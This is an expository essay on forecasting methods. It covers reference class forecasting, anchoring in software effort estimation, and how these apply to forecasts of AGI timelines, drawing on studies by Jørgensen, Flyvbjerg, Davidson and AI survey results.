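Suppose the company with the billing release has records of ten earlier releases. Dividing the time each one took by its estimate gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.4. The mean is 1.3, the ratio that turned the lead engineer's 30 weeks into 39. The median is 1.15, so the new release has an even chance of finishing by about week 35. Eight of the ten ratios are 1.4 or lower, so a manager who wants to be about 80% sure of meeting a promised date should allow 42 weeks.

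The ratios already include the delays that nobody listed. The forecaster can still place the new release higher or lower in the distribution, for example because the team is inexperienced. This adjustment can reintroduce optimism, because planners can usually think of a reason their own project will go better than most.

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. He and several colleagues planned a textbook and guessed that it would take one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the only experienced textbook writer among them how long such books usually took. The colleague could not remember one that had taken less than seven years, and said about 40% of such projects were never finished. The group carried on as before because the forecast "seemed unreal", and the book took eight years. If the colleague had remembered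 only finished books, the group would have heard a realistic date but nothing about the substantial chance of never finishing.

### Tests of the method

Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink ran a randomized experiment for *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* (2016). Participants read about a planned software project, estimated how long its features would take to develop, and recommended which ones to include before a fixed deadline. Some saw how long past work had taken, and some played the role of a consultant instead of a developer. Both changes reduced underestimation and the tendency to plan too many features, but neither eliminated them.

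Shmueli and colleagues' participants saw the records and then used their own judgement, which may be why some of their optimism remained. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) tested forecasts taken directly from the outcomes of similar past projects. On data from real projects, these forecasts predicted cost and time better than the usual methods, which included simulations and projections from a project's progress so far.

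Someone still has to decide which projects are similar. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar enough to share a class. A study of public budgeting, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, calls attempts to eliminate bias futile, because biased estimates help a project gain attention. This suggests that people with a stake in a project will resist an unwelcome class, though it does not show that the records are wrong.

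They can do so by calling the project unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the leaders of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about 5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 9). The researchers think that leaders who see their project as unique fail to learn from others. But the leaders answered after their projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique to excuse its overrun, and truly novel projects may also be harder. The researchers found no correlation with schedule overruns, which matter more to anyone forecasting a date.

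### What a heavy tail does to an average

Even a well-chosen class can mislead a forecaster who uses only its average. *Double Whammy* (2013) describes an organisation whose 867 IT projects overran their budgets by 286% on average, although the median project came in 38% under budget. A manager who relied on the average would nearly quadruple every project's budget.

A minority of projects can cause this. In the larger dataset of 4,677 projects, 11% cost more than twice their budgets. Under the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to those projects, with an exponent of 2.3, their average cost is

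2 × (2.3 − 1) ÷ (2.3 − 2) ≈ 8.7 times the budget

The 11% of projects with a mean cost-to-budget ratio of 8.7 contribute about 0.96 (0.11 × 8.7) to the overall mean of 1.8. The other 89% cost, on average, roughly what was budgeted.

A small class may contain one of these disasters or none. If 100 projects had a mean cost-to-budget ratio of 1.0, adding the worst project in the dataset, which cost 280 times its budget, would raise the mean to about 3.8 but hardly change the median.

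*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had a tail so heavy that the theoretical mean is infinite. With an infinite mean, the average never converges, however many records a company collects. The earlier fit implies a finite mean, so the two analyses differ on how heavy the tail is. In either case, the median and the percentiles are safer guides than the mean.

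Schedule overruns are less extreme than cost overruns. For 962 projects with data on duration, the fitted exponent was 3.3. About 20% of projects in the tail that reach a given ratio of actual to planned time go on to reach twice that ratio, compared with 41% for cost. The dataset leaves out cancelled projects, so it can't show how often planned systems were never delivered.

### Close and distant analogies

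A software estimator often has only one or two similar projects to go on. This can work very well if they are close enough, as it did for the two of Jørgensen's seven teams that remembered similar projects and their hours. It can also fail badly. A large government organisation once finished a project exactly as planned, with exceptionally skilled staff and far higher productivity than usual, and then predicted that a similar project would take the same time. The second project went more like a normal one, so it ran far over budget and schedule, and the organisation had to cut its scope to avoid a worse failure.

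The organisation should have moved its prediction towards the results of a wider set of projects. Suppose the most similar past release took 20 weeks, but the company's usual pace implies 40 for a release of this size. A simple rule of thumb weights the two equally, which gives 30 weeks. The closest case deserves more weight if similar projects usually take similar times, and less if they vary widely. When several analogies seem about equally good, their average or median is likely to do as well as a more sophisticated combination.

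Distant analogies cause a different error, because people tend to judge two tasks as more alike once they compare them. Jørgensen, in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort*, asked 69 developers to compare a system that had taken more than 200 hours to build with one that had taken less than 20, a difference of more than 180 hours. The median estimate of the difference was 80 hours among developers who used the small system as their reference and 40 hours among those who used the large one. The second group also estimated the large system at only 64 hours.

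Both errors are easy to make with AI. A forecaster would make both by using the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, to estimate how fast a well-funded effort can reach AGI. Apollo is famous partly because it succeeded, and its engineers already knew the physics they needed.

### Years of AI research without success

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) is the most careful attempt to apply reference classes to AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had learned only how much effort went into the field and that it had not produced AGI.

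The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. Davidson's rule for updating on failures then gives

chance of AGI in the next m years = m ÷ (F + n + m − 1)

Here n is the number of years that have failed so far, and 1/F is the chance of success someone would have assigned to the first year. The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule equivalent to setting F to 2. Under this rule, with 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 ÷ 81, or 20%. But the chance of AGI would also have been 50% in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which Davidson considers far too high.

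He used reference classes to choose a better F. The last column below shows the year by which the formula gives a 50% chance of AGI, counting from the end of 2020.

| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 20% | 2085 |
| Ambitious research fields, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 2133 |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% | 2253 |
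| Ambitious research fields, conservative | 1/300 | 4% | 2383 |
| Ambitious research fields, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 5083 |

Davidson preferred a figure of about 1/300, and warned that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The starting year matters too. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. It falls to 9% if the count starts in 1956, and to 3% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers were first trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

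Changing the definition of a trial can raise the forecast further. If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as a trial, AI gets more trials per year than a typical field, because the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year while the research workforce in the United States had grown by about 4%. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 then rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run counts instead, the estimate rises to 15%. He combined the three versions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was only 20%.

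A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the model useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson had anticipated objections to the idea of trials. His results depend mainly on the inputs, and a forecaster can choose a distribution for the total time required without imagining any trials. For example, a first-year chance of 1/300 means expecting an even chance of success within about 300 years.

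A greater weakness is that the model leaves out what AI can do. Davidson did this deliberately because he wanted a starting point that other evidence could adjust. But six more years without AGI then lower the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, regardless of what AI learned to do in those years. Davidson wrote in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that his overall 8% would fall to about 4% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028.

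The computation version at least responds to the pace of investment. Davidson's more cautious assumption was that the largest training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, with computation a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. Such a run would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. At the fourfold to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues report, companies would reach that level in four to six years instead of 16. The chances that this assumption spread over the whole period have therefore probably passed already, but new ones will also come sooner.

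### Reference class tennis

Other reference classes give different results. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that research fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, more than three centuries before the date implied by his preferred first-year chance. The dates differ largely because the list contains only successes and he lowered his conservative estimate to allow for this. If the same fields had also pursued 11 technologies that never worked, the median wait would be at least as long as the slowest success.

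Another possible reference class is technologies with steadily falling costs. Their price records are far better than any record of research programmes, but forecasters can use them only to predict when a technology will reach a given price. They still have to decide how much computation AGI needs, and that choice moved the Biological Anchors forecast by years.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One of his opponents put the idea of an AI-driven intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson put it in the class of sudden accelerations in growth, which have happened four times, with the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago.

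Hanson's class at least contains events, but four cases are too few to predict the date of the next one. The interval between farming and industry was about 200 times shorter than the interval between the arrival of humans and farming. If the next interval had shrunk as much, another acceleration would have come about 50 years after industry began, in the middle of the 19th century.

Kokotajlo thinks that people use the reputation of reference classes to support much weaker arguments. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things that people call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, and accepts that a real reference class needs a larger sample and a closer analogy than most comparisons offer. None of the classes for AGI meets both requirements. Davidson had the best data for mathematical conjectures but considered them the least informative, because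 proving a conjecture is unlike building AGI. He considered ambitious research fields the most informative but had only 11 hand-picked examples of them.

### Milestones or forecasts of milestones

A reference class can contain milestones, such as Davidson's 11 technologies, or forecasts of milestones, such as the ten estimates for earlier billing releases. A class of milestones gives a date directly. A class of forecasts shows how to correct a forecast that someone has already made, which is how software companies usually use such a class.

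Past forecasts of AGI are nearly useless as a reference class. AGI has not arrived, so every forecast that has come due was too early. That would be true whether AGI were one year away or 500, so the 0% success rate mostly shows that some people predicted early dates. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of later dates.

Forecasts of narrower achievements have been wrong in both directions. At least 27 of the 31 self-driving predictions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were too early, which suggests moving AI forecasts later, but Erdil's two milestones arrived in about a third of the time he had allowed, which suggests moving them earlier. A useful reference class would have to match the AI forecast in both the kind of achievement and the way the forecaster reached the date.

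Revisions to forecasts offer some evidence about their accuracy before the outcomes are known. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computation have also moved earlier. Forecasters who already took account of the available evidence should not keep revising in a predictable direction, so the shift suggests that the older forecasts were too late. It cannot show that the newer forecasts are right, because that would require comparing them with outcomes.

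### When no close analogue exists

Jørgensen's rule for software is to estimate in parts when no very similar project exists. The rule gives AI forecasters a good reason to distrust a single historical analogy. It gives them a weaker reason to trust a list of missing advances, because AI forecasters have no standard list of parts to work from.

Reference classes can still help with some parts of the forecast. Companies have built many data centres and chip factories, so a forecaster can look up how long these took and how late they were. No comparable record exists for a missing algorithm, so that part of the forecast should keep a very wide range.

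For the milestone as a whole, a forecaster can use Davidson's probability as he intended, as a starting point. Suppose someone judges that AI's progress since 2020 is 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20:

new odds = 20 × (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 1.74

This raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to about 63%, the bottom of his range from 1% to 17%, and the top from 18% to 81%. Forecasters who agree on how to read recent progress can therefore still end up far apart if they start from different reference classes. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, and it can't come from a reference class.

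## Anchoring in software estimates and AI forecasts

Forecasters have to choose a factor like that 20 by judgement, and judgements drift towards numbers or wording people saw beforehand. Researchers have shown this effect in randomized experiments on software estimators. For AI forecasters, the experimental evidence covers only the wording of survey questions, and any other anchoring effects are inferred.

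### A customer's stated expectation

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment in which software professionals estimated the same system from the same specification. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable, another read 50 hours, and a control group saw no figure. The two groups that saw a figure were also told that the customer knew very little about the work involved and that they should not let the customer's expectation affect their estimates.

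The estimates averaged 555 hours in the group given the customer's high figure of 1,000 hours, 456 in the group given no figure, and 99 in the group given the low figure of 50. The high figure moved the average about a fifth of the way from 456 to 1,000, and the low figure moved it almost nine-tenths of the way to 50. Most participants said the customer's number had not influenced them at all. Jørgensen does not give the group sizes, so the averages may be imprecise.

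A specification's length or irrelevant details can anchor an estimate, just as a number can. Students estimated 117 hours for a program with a one-page specification and 173 hours when the same text filled seven pages. Professionals estimated 20 hours for a task, and 39 hours when the specification also contained irrelevant details, such as which other programs the users had.

### Asking how much fits into a week

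The form of the question can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave 54 employees of a web-development company the same list of requirements. About half estimated the hours for the whole system. The others first estimated how many requirements the company could deliver in a week with 30 hours of work, and then how many hours the remaining requirements would take.

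The median total was 220 hours for the usual question and 85 for the alternative. People who answered the alternative question allowed about 10 hours per requirement in the first week and 13 afterwards, compared with 28 in the other group. They seem to have assumed too fast a pace for the first week and then applied it to the remaining work. Nobody recorded how long the system really took, but 46 companies that estimated an almost identical one gave a median of 190 hours, so 85 was probably too low.

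A repeat with other professionals gave medians of 200 and 120 hours. If the question made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 19% of the time, so the repeat is weak evidence on its own.

Further experiments with students suggest that the length of the period acts as an anchor. Students first estimated how much a friend could copy by hand in either half an hour or two hours, then how long the friend would need to copy 24 pages. The median answers to the first question were four pages in half an hour and eight in two hours, so students given the shorter period imagined a pace twice as fast. Their median estimate for all 24 pages was 270 minutes, compared with 420 minutes among students given two hours.

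The answer to "How much can you finish this week?" is a guess about the future, though the question resembles a throughput forecast. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik suggest asking instead how many requirements the team normally finishes in a week, which makes the estimator consult past records.

### Smaller effects in the field

People in a seminar have only a few minutes and nothing at stake, so Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, studied estimation in ordinary work. They paid 46 outsourcing companies in Eastern Europe and Asia an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies did not know they were in an experiment and expected to spend between 40 and 200 hours on the estimates. Each received, at random, either the original specification of a project or an altered one.

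The laboratory figures below are averages and the field figures are medians.

| Alteration | Laboratory estimate (hours) | Field estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on fewer pages | 173 → 117 (−32%) | 330 → 295 (−11%) |
| Customer expects a very low cost | 456 → 99 (−78%) | 956 → 724 (−24%) |
| Customer wants delivery within three weeks | Similar to the field effect | 214 → 142 (−34%) |

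The low-cost anchors were about equally extreme in the laboratory and the field. The laboratory anchor of 50 hours was 11% of the control group's average, and the field anchor, a budget that would buy about 100 hours, was 10% of the control median. Yet the effect in the field was less than a third as large. Telling companies that the old system had taken little effort also had a much smaller effect than similar information had in the laboratory.

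Only the short schedule had a large, statistically significant effect. Jørgensen had called the budget's effect significant in his 2008 account, so the evidence on the budget is less settled. A moderate effect would also be hard to detect because the companies' estimates varied so widely, from 240 to 3,371 hours for the project with the budget.

If a three-week deadline changes the effort required, it should increase it, because more people have to work at once and coordinate. Jørgensen and Grimstad, in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, suggest that information still influences estimates in field settings when it is relevant to the work but misleading about the effort. A company can ignore the number of pages, but it has to plan around a delivery date. Some companies may also have planned a simpler system to meet the deadline, which would be a sensible response, not a bias.

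AI forecasters read a lot of this kind of information. For example, a company's target date for automating its own research is relevant to when that will happen, but may be a poor guide to how much work remains. If the software result carries over to AI forecasters, they will find such dates harder to disregard than an arbitrary number, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Warnings and experience

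The professionals who averaged 99 hours had received a clear warning, so a warning is not enough to prevent anchoring. The experiment can't show whether the warning reduced the effect, because everyone who saw the customer's figure also received the warning. Jørgensen thinks knowing about their own biases helps people only indirectly, by persuading them to choose a safer procedure.

Experience may help, but the evidence is mixed. The field experiment accepted only estimators who had worked on similar projects, and most of the effects were small. Those estimators also had far more time than people in a seminar, so either their experience or the extra time could explain the small effects. Aranda (2012), in *Software development estimation biases*, summarises three further experiments in which Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers and found bias along most of the dimensions they examined,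 including experience and skill. The bias was stronger in people who attach more importance to relationships and social context, which suggests that wanting to please the customer plays some part.

Jørgensen's main advice is to keep misleading information away from the estimators. Someone else should prepare a version of the specification without it, and anyone who knows the desired outcome should stay out of the estimation. If the estimate is too high for the client's budget, the client should cut features rather than lower the estimate.

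### How survey questions change the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers two very similar questions in successive surveys. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asks when this will be true of every occupation. Both tell respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these dates for a 50% chance:

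| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so the forecast dates for the two should be close. The researchers at AI Impacts don't know why they differ. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have left them with a late date in mind. But the questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

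Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction about feasibility, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest in the preprint of the same paper. The mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

A second comparison is cleaner because both groups forecast the same milestone. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the time to an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Perhaps the fixed periods act as anchors, because asking about the next 40 years makes 40 years seem a reasonable time to wait, but this is only a guess. *Forecasting AI Progress*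 (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey, also leaves the cause open, and nobody knows which format gives better forecasts.

The two effects together can make the answers hard to reconcile. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers about automating every occupation. Respondents who had to name a year gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance, while those who had to give a probability gave a median of 10% within 50 years and zero within ten. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He prefers to pool the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

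Of seven articles that Adamczewski found citing either result, six gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and one gave both dates. Forecasters who start from expert opinion are therefore more likely to start from 2047 than from 2116.

The newest survey in the series, from December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The survey question left little room for misunderstanding, so careful wording would not have prevented the error.

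Analysts can also change the meaning of an answer after people have given it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the panel's members estimated what percentage of them would, in 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. The institute then reported the average for the fastest scenario, 23%, as that scenario's probability. These are different quantities, since a member who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario may see no chance that most of them will.

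### Adjusting from one figure

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Cotra explains how she estimated algorithmic progress for Biological Anchors. She took published halving times as "anchoring points" and adjusted them upward. The halving time was 16 months in her main source and 13 to 36 months in a colleague's summary of older research, and she settled on two to three and a half years.

Starting from a measurement is sensible, and hers contained real information, unlike the customer's 50 hours. People who anchor usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough, whereas she adjusted in the wrong direction, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate of a threefold improvement each year, which means halving every 7.6 months (12 ÷ log₂ 3).

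The starting figure may still have limited what she considered. Her whole range was on the slow side of it. She explained why she expected slower progress but gave no similar reasons for a faster rate, though she thought some readers would prefer one. Writing down reasons on both sides before adjusting would have taken little effort, but we can't know whether it would have changed her estimate.

A model's output can become an anchor for the forecaster's own estimate. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from the AI Futures Project's model. These figures felt too confident to him, partly because the model leaves out some factors, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. This doubled the chance that the automated coder arrives after 2034, from about 10% to 20%. But he might have chosen quite different numbers if he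 hadn't seen the model's first.

### Choosing parameters without looking at the date

A forecaster who already expects a milestone in 2028 may unintentionally choose parameters that produce that date. In the same update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that they had done their best not to look at the results while choosing parameters. The one exception they disclosed was that Lifland had seen the results of the simple version of the coding-uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

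The disclosure lets readers give Lifland's uplift forecast less weight as separate evidence, but it does not show that seeing the results changed his numbers. Forecasters who avoid the results are not fully blind to them either. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without doing the calculation in his head, but he had worked on such models for more than a year and presumably had some idea which values lead to early dates.

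Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. One extrapolated coding uplift, another the time horizon, and the third the leading AI company's revenue. He described the answers as independent, and their agreement made him slightly more confident.

However, Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three methods. He judged what time horizon and what revenue correspond to an automated coder, while the project's full model inferred the corresponding coding uplift from his estimates of the current uplift and its doubling time. The project then used the same model of growth in effective compute to produce each date. If that growth model overstates how much AI will speed up research before an automated coder arrives, all three dates will be too early.

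Suppose the typical error of each method is 12 months. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is

12 ÷ √3 ≈ 6.9 months

If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is

12 × √((1 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 3) ≈ 11.2 months

The other two methods then add very little. Agreement between methods suggests that the errors they don't share are small, but it gives no information about the errors they share. The correlation of 0.8 is only an example, and nobody has measured the real one. Kokotajlo claimed only a slight increase in confidence, which seems about right.

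Kokotajlo found further support by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. Events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. The comparison is evidence, but Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so its timetable is not an independent forecast.

### More parts, more places for an anchor

An anchor can directly distort the single number in a holistic forecast. A decomposition requires many numbers, each with its own wording, starting figure and adjustment. Estimators also find it hard to explain how they get from understanding a task to putting a number on it, a step Jørgensen calls particularly poorly understood. They have to take that step for every part of a decomposition.

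Having more parts does not always make the total worse. If unrelated anchors pull some parts up and others down, the errors partly cancel. The danger is a common anchor, such as a date the forecaster already believes. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the simple uplift model gives 21 months. Suppose he had made the current gain 20% larger, the doubling time 20% shorter and the target gain 20% smaller:

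4 × log₂(15.2 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 15 months

Moving all three by 20% in the other direction gives 29 months. A reviewer would probably accept any of these changes, since the evidence leaves each parameter uncertain by much more than 20%.

A shared anchor distorts a product of probabilities even more. If it lowers each of ten probabilities by 10%, their product falls by 65%.

Estimating the parts separately can weaken a shared anchor. Different people could set the growth rate, the starting level and the threshold, each without seeing the others' figures or the resulting date. The 2022 forecasting tournament came close to this when superforecasters predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model as separate questions. Those inputs implied a chance of transformative AI by 2070 about ten times as high as their median forecast when asked directly. Had they seen the implied figure first, some might have adjusted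 their inputs to narrow the gap, which would have hidden the conflict.

Separate estimators still need to form their own views. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time of coding uplift. This may well have improved his estimate, but it also made his forecast and Lifland's less independent. Blind estimation can't supply a forgotten part, correct a mistaken formula or help when everyone relies on the same flawed data.

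Examining a model's output can also reveal problems in the model. titotal found that the AI 2027 model implied implausibly fast progress in 2025 only by running it and examining its output. Forecasters can keep this check by recording their parameters before they run the model, then publishing every later change with the reason for it and the model's predicted date before and after. No experiment has tested whether this makes AI forecasts more accurate, but it would let readers see which parameters the forecaster changed after seeing the output.

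## How the methods scored on questions with known answers

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet. But people have used the same methods to forecast software effort, technology costs and AI test results, and many of those outcomes are now known.

### Experts against formal models

Formal models such as COCOMO use a formula for the last step of estimating effort, whereas experts use intuition. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) compared the average errors of the two in sixteen studies. Experts did better in ten and models in six. Jørgensen's earlier review of fifteen studies found an even split.

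The experts' lead over the models is small. Twelve of the studies reported the average error as a percentage. Weighted by the number of observations in each study, the average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Leaving out one laboratory study with very poor estimates brings both to 78%. In the six field studies, experts were more accurate in three and models in the other three, and none of the differences was large.

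Models did better when they were built from the organisation's own past projects. Such models were more accurate than the average expert in four studies, less accurate in two and had mixed results in three. Models that assumed the same relationship between size and effort everywhere were more accurate than the average expert in one study, less accurate in four and had mixed results in one. Biological Anchors and the AI 2027 model also have the weakness of not being fitted to an organisation's past results, since no company has a record of finished AI milestones.

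In other fields, formulas have beaten experts much more clearly. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote in 1986 that, of about 90 studies on subjects from football results to liver disease, barely half a dozen showed even a weak tendency in the experts' favour. Jørgensen suggests two reasons why software might differ. Its technology keeps changing, so relationships measured on old projects may not hold for new ones. Experts also know things that nobody enters into the model, such as which programmer will do the work. This extra knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because experts were also more accurate in three of the four studies in which experts and models used the same information.

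Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing an expert. Among twenty experienced programmers, accuracy on earlier tasks correlated with accuracy on later ones at 0.40. Using past errors to pick the more overoptimistic of two programmers worked 68% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip.

Combining methods was a fairly safe choice in the four studies that tried it. In one of them, a simple average of an expert's estimate and two models' estimates was more accurate than the best single method, because when one estimate was far off, at least one of the others usually was not.

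### Simple formulas and technology costs

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's *Simple Versus Complex Forecasting* (2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from other fields. It called a method simple if the people relying on the forecast could easily understand it. Complex methods raised the error by 27% on average, so if a simple method missed by 20%, a complex one would typically miss by about 25%.

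This is a reason to be wary of AI forecasting models with dozens of parameters, but not of decomposition itself. Armstrong also helped set out the conditions under which splitting a problem should help. The lead engineer's four-part estimate for the billing release is simple by this definition, unlike a simulation with seven correlated gaps and a changing speed of research.

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with experts' past forecasts and with what simple trend models would have predicted from earlier data. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case.

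Hindsight may have improved the models' scores. The researchers chose their formulas after the outcomes were known, when it was already clear that such formulas fit many technologies, whereas the experts made their forecasts in advance.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the superforecasters' inputs for Cotra's model, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions. The participants debated their forecasts with each other, so the results mostly measure judgement and not any particular method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On AI, the participants gave these probabilities to what then happened:

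| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four questions. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and they favour the experts by much less than 65 to 1.

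On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

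Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it beat extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores fit neither description, and a no-change rule would have failed badly on them, so the overall result is weak evidence of how extrapolation would have done on AI alone.

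Forecasters in an earlier contest on the website Metaculus, which offered cash prizes, also underestimated AI test scores. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, they overestimated other signs of progress, such as growth in computation and in the number of research papers.

### The survey for 2025

Newer forecasts of test scores have been much better. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

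| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing Python programs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
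| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five tests, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. Jørgensen's software teams were 86% sure on average and right 43% of the time. The comparison favors the AI forecasters a little, because giving an interval was optional and those who gave one may have been more careful. There were also only five outcomes, and a slightly different Cybench score would have fallen outside many of the intervals that contained the actual score.

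Epoch AI read the explanations that some forecasters gave. On Cybench, where the median forecast was furthest off, many had not extended the existing trend. They argued that the test was hard or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to climb quickly to the top of an S-shaped curve, and the median forecast was too high. Extrapolation would probably have improved the Cybench forecasts, but those SWE-bench forecasters were extrapolating too, using a curve that other tests had followed.

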